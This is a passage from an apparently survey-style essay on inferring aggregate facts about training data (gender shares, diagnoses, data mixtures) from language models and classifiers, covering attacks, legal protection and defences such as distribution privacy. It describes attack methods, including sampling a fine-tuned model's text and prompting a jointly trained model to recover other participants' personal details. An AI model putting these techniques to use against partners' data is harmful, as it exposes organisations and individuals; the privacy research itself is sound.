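Huang and colleagues also used the sampling attack to estimate how common three complaints were in a set of 50,000 conversations. Mental disorders made up 5.1% of the conversations, digestive disorders 12.7%, and childbirth, which included pregnancy and infertility, 10.6%. For Llama-3, the estimates were off by 0.6, 1.8 and 4.6 percentage points in whole-conversation mode, and by 1.4, 1.8 and 7.7 points in answer-only mode. The two modes differ less here than for gender because a doctor's reply usually deals with the complaint, while the patient's gender appears mostly in the question.

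Childbirth gave the weakest results with all three base models. Before tuning, Llama-3 wrote about it in 0.3% of texts. Tuning on whole conversations raised this to about 6%, still well below the true share. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught the model to avoid topics such as abortion. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because Llama-1 and Pythia, older models that the team had to train to follow instructions, also wrote about childbirth in fewer than 1% of texts before the medical tuning.

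The results for diagnoses are weaker evidence than those for gender because each complaint was tested at only one true share. An estimate can be close because the base model already wrote about the complaint at nearly the right rate. For mental disorders, Pythia was off by 1.8 points before tuning and 1.9 points after.

The 2026 paper added a test on medical calculations with a newer model, Qwen-2.5. The hidden share was the proportion of training examples about one kidney-function formula, which was 3%, 5% or 7%. In whole-conversation mode, sampling was off by 1.0 point and word frequencies by 0.9. Always answering 5% would be off by 1.3 points, so the attacker gained little. In answer-only mode, sampling was off by about 21 points, which means the model wrote about this formula in roughly a quarter of its texts.

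### The make-up of pre-training data

Generated text can also reveal the mixture of sources in pre-training data, the text a language model first learns from. In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) sample text from a model, sort it by type of source and correct for the sorting program's known mistakes. Suppose every text is either a web page or a book passage, and the program recognises 90% of web pages but mistakes 20% of book passages for web pages. If it labels 76% of the generated texts as web pages, the true share w satisfies 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.76, so w is 80%.

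For three of four general-purpose models, the estimated mixture of training data overlapped with the documented one by 94% to 95%. This figure depends mostly on the largest sources. For OLMo-1B, the estimated share of web pages was 84.0%, close to the documented 81.1%, but the estimated share of scientific papers was 0.09%, compared with a documented 2.3%. For a model trained on 87 programming languages, the overlap was only 30%, because many of the languages look alike. Luo and colleagues also warn that instruction tuning may distort the estimates.

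Even the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can reveal the mixture of data sources. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that needs only the tokenizer and a few samples from each candidate source. The attack works because a tokenizer's vocabulary reflects which strings of letters were common in the text used to build it. Parties that fine-tune an existing model normally keep its tokenizer, so this should concern only those that build their own.

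### Several parties' text in one model

All the models in the gender and diagnosis tests had a single data owner. If hospitals A and B tune a model together, the text it generates reflects the patients of both, so A has to subtract its own share to estimate B's, as in the attack on the classifier. If the two contribute equally, an error of 1.3 points in the pooled estimate becomes an error of 2.6 points in the estimate for B. With five equal hospitals, A can estimate the average of the other four with an error of only 1.6 points, but it cannot get a separate estimate for each by subtraction.

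The classifier experiments suggest that an attack on pooled text would be somewhat weaker than one on a single owner's model. When Zhang and colleagues linked an artificial attribute to the target, their attack was right more than 90% of the time against a single owner's model, but in some cases only 74% of the time against a pooled one. They suspect that the attacker's own data dilutes the signal. A partner does have the advantage of knowing the base model, which the word-frequency attack relied on in answer-only mode.

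Text can also reveal which hospital it came from. If B's doctors begin every reply with the same greeting, A could generate complete conversations, keep those with that greeting and count the female patients in them. That would give B's share of women without any subtraction, however many hospitals took part. The experiments on fine-tuned models did not test this, so whether it works is an open question.

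Under MPC, fine-tuning even a small language model can take days, so projects that pool text are more likely to use federated learning. Two tests from 2025 show that one participant in federated learning can recover pieces of the others' text. In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), four participants tuned a model on emails from Enron. In each round, the attacker had the joint model generate 30 texts without a prompt. About 10% of these texts were more than 90% similar to a training email. Comparing the models from successive rounds increased the leakage by about another 10%, because tokens from the latest batch of emails had become more likely.

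In *Simple Yet Effective*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a language model that five participants had jointly fine-tuned on Chinese legal documents. The attacker, an honest-but-curious participant, took the words that precede names, addresses and birthdays in its own documents and had the joint model continue them. It recovered up to 56.6% of the personal details that occurred only in the victim's data. The attacker cannot tell which participant a detail came from, and it would still have to separate real details from ones the model made up.

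Neither test measured aggregate information, but both support the assumption behind the sampling attack, that a jointly tuned model writes text resembling every participant's data. Other federated studies measure aggregates, but with a different kind of attacker. In *Fed-Listing* (2026), the server infers what share of a participant's records belongs to each class. It uses the changes to the last layer of a network that classifies linked records. *Whispers of Data* (2025) has the same goal and simulates virtual participants with different class shares. Secure aggregation would hide the individual updates that the server sees in *Fed-Listing*, but it would not stop an attacker who samples text, because that attacker needs only the joint model.

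### When parties share only part of a model

Parties can also keep part of the model to themselves. In multitask learning, they jointly train an encoder, which turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and each task has its own small final layer. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* shows that the encoder alone can reveal which subjects the training data covered. Without using shadow models, the attacker collects several texts on one subject, gets their embeddings from the encoder and measures how strongly they align with one another. The embeddings tend to align more strongly if the encoder was trained on that subject.

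One test used posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The encoder had trained on 70 topics, and the attacker had to pick them out from 140, using only posts that weren't in the training data. When it selected the half with the highest scores, it found 86% of the trained topics and wrongly included 14% of the others. When it selected only the top tenth, almost every choice was right. Identifying users whose posts were in the training data was much harder. Using new posts by the same users, the attacker found 58% of the users in the training data and wrongly included 42% of the others. A company could therefore hide its individual customers reasonably well from an attacker who doesn't have their records, but it couldn't hide the subjects it works on.

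### Combining attacks

Leaking how common an attribute is in the training data can also make attacks on individual records more effective. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* tested this on image classifiers. An attacker who had first inferred this proportion could assemble better-balanced examples for an attack that guesses the attribute of a single image, which raised that attack's accuracy from 50% to 89%. Using the inferred proportion to adjust the results of a membership attack raised accuracy only from 63% to 67%.

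The reverse also worked. Adding a measure of how much noise it took to change the model's predictions to the meta-classifier's usual input raised the accuracy of property inference from 89% to 96%. Language models would need a different version of this method, because text consists of separate tokens, which an attacker cannot change by tiny amounts as it can the pixels of an image.

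## Who is harmed when aggregate facts leak, and does the law cover it?

If bank A learns that 60% of bank B's customers are high earners, it still does not know what any one of them earns. Researchers disagree about whether such a leak does serious harm, and which laws might apply depends on who is harmed.

### The case that the harm is small

Domingo-Ferrer, who also doubts that membership attacks reveal much, sees no significant privacy risk in property inference, because the attacker learns about the dataset as a whole and not about any particular person in it. The paper's examples, taken from the attack literature, are inferring whether a classifier had trained on Google traffic, whether another had trained on noisy images, and whether an image generator had learned mainly from pictures of white men. Such a disclosure may embarrass the company that made the model, but it reveals hardly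 anything about the people in the data.

Statisticians aim to learn general facts about groups, and statistical offices routinely publish shares like B's. These facts can still affect individuals. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, gives an example in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A bank's anonymised loan records show that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, so the bank treats a new applicant with those attributes as a high risk. The statistic affects her although the records never included her, so better protection of the records would not have helped her.

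A leak that harms an organisation can also benefit other people. If bank A wins over bank B's high earners with a better offer, those customers benefit, and patients have good reason to want to know which hospital has unusually many people return to surgery.

### When a share describes a person

Domingo-Ferrer makes an exception for federated learning in which a participant's data describe only one or a few people. If a smartphone trains on its owner's health measurements, for example, a property of the dataset is also a property of the owner.

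When a participant contributes few records, the risk comes more from its updates than from the finished model. Suppose a clinic contributes 4 records to a pool of 4,000, and an attacker uses the model to estimate the share of pooled records with some trait. Any error in that estimate becomes 1,000 times larger when the attacker tries to work out the clinic's own share, so the finished model reveals practically nothing about the clinic alone. But an update computed from 4 patients may expose them directly, unless secure aggregation hides it. If every participant is one person, noise that hides a whole participant, as in Google's system for phones, also protects aggregate facts about that person's data.

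A share of 0% or 100% describes everyone in the dataset, however large the dataset is. The EDPB gives the example of a staff survey where a manager sees only how many team members chose each answer. If the whole team took part and nobody gave a score above 3 out of 5, the manager knows that every member is critical of the company. Extreme shares are also the easiest to detect, as Suri and Evans found for census data with no women.

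### Competitors, hospitals and communities

Most arguments that these leaks cause harm concern organisations. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses the make-up of a rival's customer base to plan a marketing campaign. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* adds that a company's customer-service chats may reveal its typical customer, and a hospital's chats may reveal the proportion of its patients with HIV. Many businesses and medical practices would want to keep such facts private. The loss would probably be greater for organisations whose data reflects their strategy, such as a retailer with data on sales by product or a drug company with unpublished protein structures.

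A fact about a group can also hurt its members without identifying any of them. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a Native American people in Arizona, gave blood samples for research on diabetes. They later found that university researchers had also used the samples to study schizophrenia and inbreeding. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 and return the samples.

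Lebanon distributes parliamentary seats and high offices among its religious communities, so each community's share of the population carries great political weight. The last official census, in 1932, counted slightly more Christians than Muslims. Christians held six parliamentary seats for every five held by Muslims until a 1989 peace agreement provided for equal numbers. Lebanon has not held a census since 1932, largely because the result could unsettle this arrangement. A model trained on the records of most Lebanese hospitals might reveal the current shares, which the state has chosen not to measure.

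### Evidence from outside experiments

The Havasupai and Lebanese disputes did not involve a trained model. In 2017, the fitness company Strava published a world map of exercise routes that exposed organisations through aggregate data. The map combined all users' routes and named nobody, but in January 2018 observers noticed that it showed the outlines of military bases in countries such as Afghanistan and Syria, where few other people used the app. The US Department of Defense later banned the use of location features on devices in operational areas. Anyone could read this information off the map, whereas getting it from a classifier's answers requires an attack.

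There seems to be no public record of a company using property inference against a partner. That is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because joint training between competitors is new, the queries look like ordinary use, and a successful attacker would have no reason to report it. But rivals also have simpler sources, such as market research and employees who change jobs. The commercial harm is plausible but undemonstrated, and it should be greatest where a rival has no other way to get the information.

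### Facts that the model has to learn

Some aggregate facts leak because the classifier needs them. After full training, the average probability that an ordinary logistic regression with a constant feature predicts over its training records equals the share of those records marked "suspicious". Suppose A has flagged 1,000 of its 100,000 customers, and the average for the pool of 150,000 is 0.8%. The pool then contains 1,200 flagged customers, 200 of them among B's 50,000. B has therefore flagged 0.4% of its customers, compared with 1% for A, which might suggest that B monitors its accounts less carefully.

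A could only estimate the average, because it does not have B's records. But B can't reasonably demand a classifier that hides the rate completely, because the classifier's probabilities would then be wrong.

The share of women among B's customers is different, because the banks don't need the classifier to reveal it. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* says that leakage is hard to avoid when a property is connected to what the model learns, but that the properties people worry about are often unrelated to the task. In principle, a model could do its task without revealing these unrelated properties, which leaves room for a defence. They can still leak, though, as the attacks on gender in the census data showed.

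Under the cryptographic definition, the banks have agreed to reveal everything that anyone can compute from the classifier. The managers who sign the contract probably think they have agreed only to share a tool for detecting money laundering. To avoid this misunderstanding, they could list before training the facts they are willing to reveal, such as the rate of flagged customers and the link between foreign transfers and laundering, and those they are not, such as the distribution of incomes.

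A classifier can need some information about an attribute but not all of it. If income helps to predict laundering, the classifier needs the relationship between the two, but not the number of B's customers who are rich. Hartmann and colleagues' result suggests that including income as a feature would help limit leakage of that number.

### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could obtain personal data about the people in the training data, either directly from the model or through queries, by any means they are reasonably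 likely to use.

This test concerns individuals, so a classifier could pass it and still reveal B's share of high earners. The EDPB's list of attacks that developers might test includes membership inference and reconstruction, but not property inference. The list is open-ended, and a footnote elsewhere in the opinion cites a paper on a closely related attack, inferring correlations from models. If a developer can show that operating the model involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to that operation.

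The 2026 draft deals more directly with aggregate data, which can relate to a person if some technique can recover facts about individuals from it. In one example, a company publishes that its six engineers earn €550,000 in total, and an internal report shows that a team of five of them earns €480,000. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

For less obvious inferences, the EDPB suggests producing the result twice, once from all the data and once without the records of the person concerned. If the inference about that person works equally well both times, it comes from general knowledge about the population and does not make the result personal data. Removing one high earner barely changes B's share, so the share would almost certainly count as anonymous. Like differential privacy, this test considers only the effect of one person's records, so it leaves aggregate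 information unprotected.

The law may still protect aggregate facts indirectly. If the classifier also leaks individual records, it contains personal data, and the GDPR restricts who may receive and use it. The EDPB assesses anonymity separately for each organisation with access, so the same classifier could be anonymous for an outsider but personal data for bank A, which may recognise people with accounts at both banks. A contract that forbids bank A from identifying them does not count as a legal prohibition in this assessment.

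These rules may change. The public consultation on the draft guidelines ran until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). The EU is also negotiating amendments to the GDPR, and the member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

Guidance on federated learning also focuses on individuals. In *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warn against assuming that updates and finished models are anonymous, and recommend assessing each case. They discuss membership inference and extraction, but not property inference. They also suggest that the central server could check data quality by requesting statistics about each party's local data, which might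 disclose the facts that a competitor wants. The paper describes the technology and does not set out EDPS policy.

Similarly, the UK Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) recommends combining federated learning with other privacy techniques if the information the parties share could indirectly expose identifiable information.

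### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law protects organisations, and the information need not identify anybody. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 covers information that is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and whose holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. B's share of high earners could meet the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet, because B gave its competitor, A, a classifier from which A could estimate the share. B protected its records by using secure training, but a court might ask why it did nothing to limit what the classifier revealed, when researchers had been publishing attacks since 2013.

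B would also have to show that A acquired the secret unlawfully. The directive allows a company to learn a secret by studying or testing a product it lawfully possesses, unless it has a valid duty not to. This permits reverse engineering, and querying one's own copy of a classifier looks much like reverse engineering. B would therefore need a contract that forbids A from analysing the classifier for facts about B's data. American federal law also treats reverse engineering as a proper way to discover a secret. A's position would be weaker if it had altered its training records, because a court could regard that as deception.

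No court seems to have ruled on property inference. *Compulife v. Newman*, an American case from 2020, is a partial analogy. A competitor used a program to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website, and a federal appeals court held that this could be misappropriation of the underlying database, even though anyone could request a single quote. Similarly, a thousand queries aimed at B's customer base might be unlawful even if each one is permitted. But the competitor copied part of the database, whereas bank A would only estimate a fact about B's customer base.

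### Competition rules

Competition law protects markets and customers, so it could treat B as a participant in an unlawful exchange as well as the victim of a leak. EU law prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition, and competitors can break this rule by exchanging commercially sensitive information. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission advises that members of a data pool should in principle see only their own information and the others' aggregated information. MPC fits this advice well, but with only two banks, the aggregate shown to B's partner is B's figure.

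If A analysed the classifier in secret, this would probably not be a concerted practice, which requires some contact or understanding between competitors. The banks would face more risk if both knew what the classifier revealed and kept exchanging new versions. The two retailers that forecast demand together have more reason to worry, since sales figures can help competitors coordinate prices. How these rules apply to facts inferred from a jointly trained model is untested.

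Until 2023, American authorities generally did not challenge surveys of prices and wages among health-care providers if a third party ran the survey, the data was more than three months old, at least five providers contributed to each statistic and none accounted for more than 25% of it. Five equal parties would meet the limits on number and share, but two or three would not. When the Justice Department withdrew its support for this policy, one of its officials argued that machine learning and pricing algorithms had made older data more valuable to competitors.

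## Can aggregate facts be hidden with a mathematical guarantee?

Bank B cannot rely much on the law to protect its share of high earners, so it would be safer with a classifier that provably hides that figure. Researchers can prove that published statistics hide such a fact, provided the data owner specifies that fact beforehand and can model the data well. They have only begun to develop similar proofs for trained models.

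### Why differential privacy leaves the share exposed

Noise that hides one customer barely changes the share of high earners, because it averages zero and largely cancels out over many records. Suri and Evans point out that most differentially private methods are designed to keep aggregate statistics as accurate as possible, so a method that reveals the share precisely is working as intended.

Experiments support this. According to Suri and Evans, the 2013 study that introduced property inference tried differential privacy as a defence, without success. In *QuanText*, Wang, Lin and Fanti (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with clipped, noisy gradients on 3,000 political tweets, and separately on sets of 600 patient-doctor conversations. The privacy budget ranged from 1 to 4, which is fairly strict for language models. The attacker then used Huang and colleagues' sampling attack on texts from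 the tuned model. At every budget, the attacker's estimates of the hidden shares, such as the proportion of women among the patients, stayed close to the truth. A second differentially private method, which generates similar texts without any training, protected the shares no better.

### Stretching the guarantee to a group

Group differential privacy extends the guarantee from one record to several that change together. If a method has a budget of ε per record, its budget for k records is k × ε.

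If the banks train with a very strict privacy budget of 0.01 per record, no result can be more than 1.01 times as likely with a customer's record as without it. Bank B contributed 2,000 records in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so the budget for all of them together is 2,000 × 0.01 = 20. The limit on the ratio then rises to e^20, or about 485 million. An attack may come nowhere near this limit, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

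Changing 680 of B's 2,000 records is enough to turn a share of 33% into 67%, so B may not need to hide all of them. The budget is then 6.8 and the limit about 900, which still permits near certainty.

To get a privacy budget of 1 for all 2,000 records, the banks would have to limit the budget to 0.0005 per record. If B then published its number of high earners, the noise would have a scale of 2,000, equal to the number of records. Group guarantees are therefore useful for a family or a small team, but not for a customer base.

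### Naming the secret in advance

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala developed a more flexible framework, Pufferfish privacy, in which the data owner decides what to protect. The owner specifies three things:

1. The secrets, which are statements that may be true of the data, such as "33% of B's customers are high earners".
2. The pairs of secrets that an attacker should not be able to tell apart. The two statements in a pair must exclude each other.
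3. The distributions, which are models of how the data could have come about. They stand for what an attacker might believe about the data beforehand.

Let X be the dataset, θ one of the distributions, sᵢ and sⱼ a pair of secrets, M the procedure and T any set of results. M satisfies Pufferfish privacy if, for every pair and every θ,

Pr[M(X) ∈ T | sᵢ, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X) ∈ T | sⱼ, θ] + δ

The formula resembles the one for differential privacy, but it treats both the dataset and the noise as random. This is necessary because many different datasets have 33% high earners. The formula compares all of them, weighted by probability, with all those that have 67%.

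The privacy budget, ε, limits how much the result can change an attacker's odds. Suppose bank A thinks there is a 20% chance that B's share is 67% and an 80% chance that it is 33%, which makes the odds 1 to 4. With ε = 1, and ignoring δ, the result can raise the odds to at most 2.7 to 4, or a 40% chance. An attack with 83% accuracy would raise the same 20% to 55%.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala left open how to use their framework for aggregate secrets, and Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings took up the problem in *Attribute Privacy* (2020). Differential privacy protects the rows of a table, while attribute privacy protects a column. The result would be almost as likely if, for example, the whole income column had been different.

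Attribute privacy comes in two versions. Dataset attribute privacy protects a fact about the records the owner has collected. A hospital might use it to hide what proportion of its patients have a disease, even if the national rate is well known. Distributional attribute privacy protects a fact about the source of the records, such as the population a company targets or the success rate of an unpublished drug. The two differ most for small datasets, where the share in the sample can be far from the share in the source.

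For the dataset version, Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings add Gaussian noise to a single published number. The amount of noise depends on how much the number's expected value changes with the secret. If the number is independent of the secret, it needs no noise. The basic proof requires the number to follow a normal distribution with the same variance for every value of the secret, and the guarantee weakens if this holds only approximately.

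### Distribution privacy

Yusuke Kawamoto and Takao Murakami proposed distribution privacy in 2019 for location services, where each user sends a single record. Chen and Ohrimenko (2023), in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, applied it to whole datasets. The owner lists pairs of distributions, (θᵢ, θⱼ), and each distribution describes how the dataset would arise under one possible make-up. M satisfies distribution privacy if, for every pair on the list and every set of results S,

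Pr(M(Data) ∈ S | θᵢ) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(Data) ∈ S | θⱼ) + δ

The distributions represent the secrets, so the secrets no longer need to be stated separately. Chen and Ohrimenko's approach also needs fewer assumptions than distributional attribute privacy, which requires a model of how every column depends on the others.

B decides how much an attacker may learn by choosing the pairs. If B only wants to hide whether its share is 33% or 67%, it lists those two distributions in both orders, since either might make a given result more likely. If B wants to hide its share to within 10 percentage points, it lists every pair of shares at most 10 points apart, such as 55% and 65%.

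Shares that are further apart get weaker protection. B has not listed 20% and 60% as a pair, but four listed pairs connect them, starting with 20% and 30%, then 30% and 40%. With ε = 1, each pair allows a factor of 2.7, and the four factors multiply to about 55. Bank A might therefore learn roughly where B's share lies, but not its exact value.

### How much noise to add

The Wasserstein Mechanism is the general way to meet these definitions. Shuang Song and colleagues developed it for Pufferfish in 2017, and Chen and Ohrimenko adapted it. The number that B wants to publish has its own distribution under each make-up. The mechanism finds the way of moving probability that turns one of these distributions into the other while keeping the longest move as short as possible. The length of that longest move is the ∞-Wasserstein distance, and the mechanism adds Laplace noise with a scale of this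 distance divided by ε.

Chen and Ohrimenko illustrate the distance with two distributions over four possible results.

| Possible result | 1 | 2 | 3 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under one make-up | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Probability under the other | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

Changing the upper row into the lower one requires moving 20 points of probability from 1 to 2, 10 points from 2 to 3, and 10 points from 100 to 3. The last move covers a distance of 97, so with ε = 1 the noise has a scale of 97, although the rest of the probability moves by at most 1.

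Chen and Ohrimenko's approximate version ignores a small part of the probability and counts it towards δ. Ignoring the 10 points that start at 100 reduces the scale from 97 to 1. A δ of 10% would be far too large in practice, but with real data, leaving out a tiny fraction of extreme cases can have the same effect.

The Wasserstein Mechanism works for any shape of distribution, but the owner has to know the distribution of the result under every possible make-up of the data and calculate the distance between the distributions for every pair of make-ups. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings warn that the number of calculations can grow exponentially. The distance may also be infinite if the result has no upper limit.

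The Expected Value Mechanism avoids these calculations by assuming that the two distributions have the same shape and differ only in position. All the probability then moves the same distance, the difference between the two expected values. The owner takes the largest such difference over all pairs, divides it by ε, and uses the result as the scale of the Laplace noise.

### An average over 100 customers

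Suppose bank B publishes the average credit score of 100 customers, on a scale from 0 to 100. High earners score 50 on average and the others 30. If 50% of the customers are high earners, the expected average is 40. If 60% are, it is 42. B wants to hide whether the share of high earners is 50% or 60%.

The expected values differ by 2, so with ε = 1 the Expected Value Mechanism adds noise with a scale of 2. Instead of 40, B might publish 38.7 or 42.1. The assumption that the two distributions have the same shape is nearly true here, since the averages have almost the same spread in both cases.

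Group differential privacy would have to allow for all 100 scores changing from 0 to 100, which would move the average by 100. The noise would then have a scale of 100, and B might publish −60 or 170. The Expected Value Mechanism needs much less noise because it hides only the difference that B has specified, while group differential privacy has to hide the difference between any two tables, including tables that no bank would ever have.

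If the scores have a standard deviation of 20, the average of 100 scores has a standard deviation of 2 even without noise. An attacker who guesses "60%" whenever the average is above 41 would be right 69% of the time without noise and 63% of the time with it. If both shares are equally likely beforehand, the guarantee limits any attack to being right at most 73% of the time.

A larger dataset does not reduce the noise this protection needs. Under differential privacy, each customer affects an average less as the dataset grows, so a large bank can publish the average with hardly any noise. But the difference between 40 and 42 remains 2 whether B has 100 customers or 100,000. With 100,000, the average without noise would almost certainly reveal the share, because the average's natural variation is only 0.06.

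Pooling reduces the noise needed. If bank A adds 100 customers of its own, B's secret moves the joint average by 1 instead of 2, so a noise scale of 1 is enough. The banks would have to generate this noise jointly under MPC.

### Several statistics at once

If the owner publishes several numbers, the noise on all of them adds up to a large total error. Chen and Ohrimenko describe two ways to reduce it.

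One approach is to add noise only in the direction in which the secret shifts the statistics. Suppose a company wants to hide the share of women among its customers, and the customers' average income and average investment change in a fixed proportion to each other as that share rises. The company can draw one random number and add it to both averages, scaled to that proportion. Combinations of the two averages that don't change with the share of women then stay exact.

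The other is to count the natural variation of the data as part of the noise. In one of their examples with two statistics, hiding the secret takes a variance of 28.5 in every direction. The data already supply 10 in one direction and 25 in the other, so the noise has to add only 18.5 and 3.5. Sometimes the data vary so much that the owner can publish the exact statistics. This assumes the attacker does not know the records behind the variation. In a joint project, bank A knows its own records, so only the variation in B's data counts.

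### A test on census records

Chen and Ohrimenko tried this on the Adult census data. They published five statistics about groups of 100 people: average age, average years of education, average weekly working hours, the number of women and the number of people who had never married. The secret was whether 45% or 55% of the group had a high income. To model the data, they drew 1,000 groups for each share and calculated the average and spread of the five statistics.

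The attacker drew 200 practice groups from separate auxiliary data and trained a meta-classifier on their statistics. Without any defence, the meta-classifier was right 75% of the time. The table shows the results for Gaussian noise with δ = 0.001. The error is the square root of the summed squared errors across all five statistics.

| Method | Error, ε = 0.2 | Error, ε = 1 | Error, ε = 5 | Attack accuracy, ε = 0.2 | Attack accuracy, ε = 1 | Attack accuracy, ε = 5 |
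|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Value Mechanism | 177 | 35 | 7.1 | 50% | 51% | 54% |
| With both savings | 70 | 13 | 1.2 | 51% | 55% | 74% |
| Group differential privacy | 7,395 | 1,540 | 293 | – | – | – |

At ε = 1, the error was 44 times smaller with the Expected Value Mechanism than with group differential privacy, and 115 times smaller with both savings. Chen and Ohrimenko's comparison is fair in that nothing else offered a guarantee for whole datasets. But group differential privacy is a very weak baseline, because its error of 1,540 makes the results unusable when the numbers mostly lie between 10 and 100.

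An error of 35 is still large. Spread evenly, it is about 16 per statistic, so an average education of 10 years could appear as 26. The version with both savings is more accurate. Its lowest error was 1.2, at ε = 5, but the attack was still right 74% of the time, almost as often as without noise. The proof for Gaussian noise also covers only values of ε up to 1, so the results at ε = 5 have no guarantee. At ε = 0.1 the attack's accuracy fell to about 50% for every version, but the noise was about ten times as large as at ε = 1.

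The error also depends on which fact is being hidden. With both savings, it was smaller than that of ordinary differential privacy when the two income shares were at most 12 points apart. For the share of people who work in the private sector, which is less closely tied to the five statistics, this held for gaps of up to 28 points. Zhang and colleagues' attack on pooled training distinguished 33% from 67%, a gap of 34 points, and hiding a gap that wide would take much more noise.

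The guarantee also depends on a model of the data, which Chen and Ohrimenko assume an expert can supply. They prove that if the true and assumed distributions differ by a factor of at most e^λ, apart from rare cases, the budget rises from ε to ε + 2λ, so small errors in the model weaken the guarantee only slightly. But two rival banks may find it hard to agree on a model, since B would have to describe how its customers' features relate to their incomes without revealing the share.

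### Publishing more than once

Pufferfish privacy budgets need not add up across computations the way differential privacy budgets do, as *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) shows with a deliberately extreme example.

Suppose B's secret is whether its share is 33% or 67%. A program takes B's real customer table, invents a second one with the other share, and publishes both, always with the 33% table first. A reader sees one table of each kind, and both look equally genuine, so the program reveals nothing about the share and its budget is zero. If B runs the program again, the program invents a new false table but publishes the same real one. A can then identify the real table because it appears in both outputs, and so learns all of B's customers.

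Distribution privacy has the same weakness, because its formula has the same form. The bank's program is unrealistic, but it shows that a proof for one release does not automatically carry over to two. This matters for training, which consists of thousands of small computations on the same data, and for projects that release an updated model every few months.

Bai and colleagues prove that Pufferfish budgets add up reliably only if the method also satisfies conditions much like those of differential privacy. They therefore recommend starting from an existing differentially private method and converting its budget. The conversion depends on how strongly the records influence one another.

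### From statistics to trained models

Chen and Ohrimenko did not test their mechanisms on a trained model. In principle, the banks could treat the 30 weights of a logistic regression as 30 published numbers. They would train many practice models on data with each possible share, as an attacker would, measure how the average weights differ, and add noise in proportion to the difference. This would be much harder for a neural network, because its neurons are interchangeable.

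Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Sliced Rényi Pufferfish Privacy*, add the noise during training instead. Each step averages the clipped gradients of a batch. If clipping limits each gradient to length C, and changing the secret changes K of the B records in a batch, the average can move by at most 2KC/B. The noise added at each step has to hide this movement.

With a batch of 500 records and C = 0.5, changing one record can move the average gradient by at most 0.002. If B's share changes from 33% to 67% and the whole batch comes from B, about 170 records change, which can move the average by up to 0.34. The average gradient cannot be longer than 0.5, so noise that hides a movement of 0.34 would also hide most of what the model is supposed to learn.

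Zhang and Vorobeychik avoided this problem in their experiment by choosing a tiny secret. They trained an image classifier on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10 and hid whether cats made up 10.000% or 10.004% of them, a difference of two photographs. Accuracy was low at strict privacy budgets and reached 60% to 70% at the loosest. Noise calculated for group differential privacy gave lower accuracy at every budget, and at strict budgets the classifier was close to guessing. The method is an improvement, but a bank that wants to hide two customers in 50,000 can already use ordinary differential privacy. The guarantee is also weaker than full Pufferfish privacy because it compares the possible results only along certain directions, and in the more accurate version it holds on average over the choice of batches.

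The same paper reports tests with larger secrets that added noise to the finished models. Each model was trained on census records of people of one race, and the attacker had to guess which of five racial groups the records came from. Heavy noise kept the attacker's accuracy close to the 20% expected from random guessing but distorted the models' parameters. The attacker's accuracy rose as the noise was reduced.

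Wang, Lin and Fanti take the opposite route and change the data before anyone trains on it. Their method, QuanText, works as follows:

1. It prepares a set of candidate make-ups, for example different proportions of male and female patients, with the help of public data.
2. It picks out the candidates closest to the real make-up and chooses one of them at random.
3. A language model rewrites the private texts so that together they match the chosen make-up, and keeps as many of the original phrases as it can.

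If there are γ candidates and the method chooses among the closest k, an attacker's chance of guessing the secret can rise by at most a factor of γ/k. With 12 candidates and a choice among the closest 6, a 10% chance could become 20%. Any model trained on the rewritten texts has the same protection, so a hospital could rewrite its own records before pooling them, without its partners' cooperation.

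When Wang, Lin and Fanti lowered the factor from 12 to 2, the attacker's average error on the tweets rose from about 1 percentage point to about 10. Their combined score for text quality fell only from 0.85 to 0.77. For factors up to 8, QuanText beat the differentially private methods on both privacy and quality.

The proof assumes that the language model carries out every rewriting instruction perfectly and that a text's style reveals little about its content. Real texts don't meet these conditions exactly. If male and female patients write differently in ways that survive the rewriting, the limit rises by an unknown amount. The limit also grows quickly with the number of features the owner wants to preserve. For the tweets, which had a topic, a stance and a sentiment, the factor of 2 applies 11 times and becomes 2,048.

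*Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) offers organisations that train on their own data a guarantee that limits the probability that an attacker can reconstruct a secret contained in particular records. The training gives less weight to records with sensitive secrets, and the resulting models were much more useful than those from ordinary differentially private training. But the guarantee protects only what the records contain, so it does not cover B's share of high earners, which is not written in any of them.

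Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, links leakage to fairness. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if it makes the same errors equally often for every group. For the banks, this would mean that it flags high earners as often as other customers among those who are really launderers, and also among those who are not. Naidu proves that

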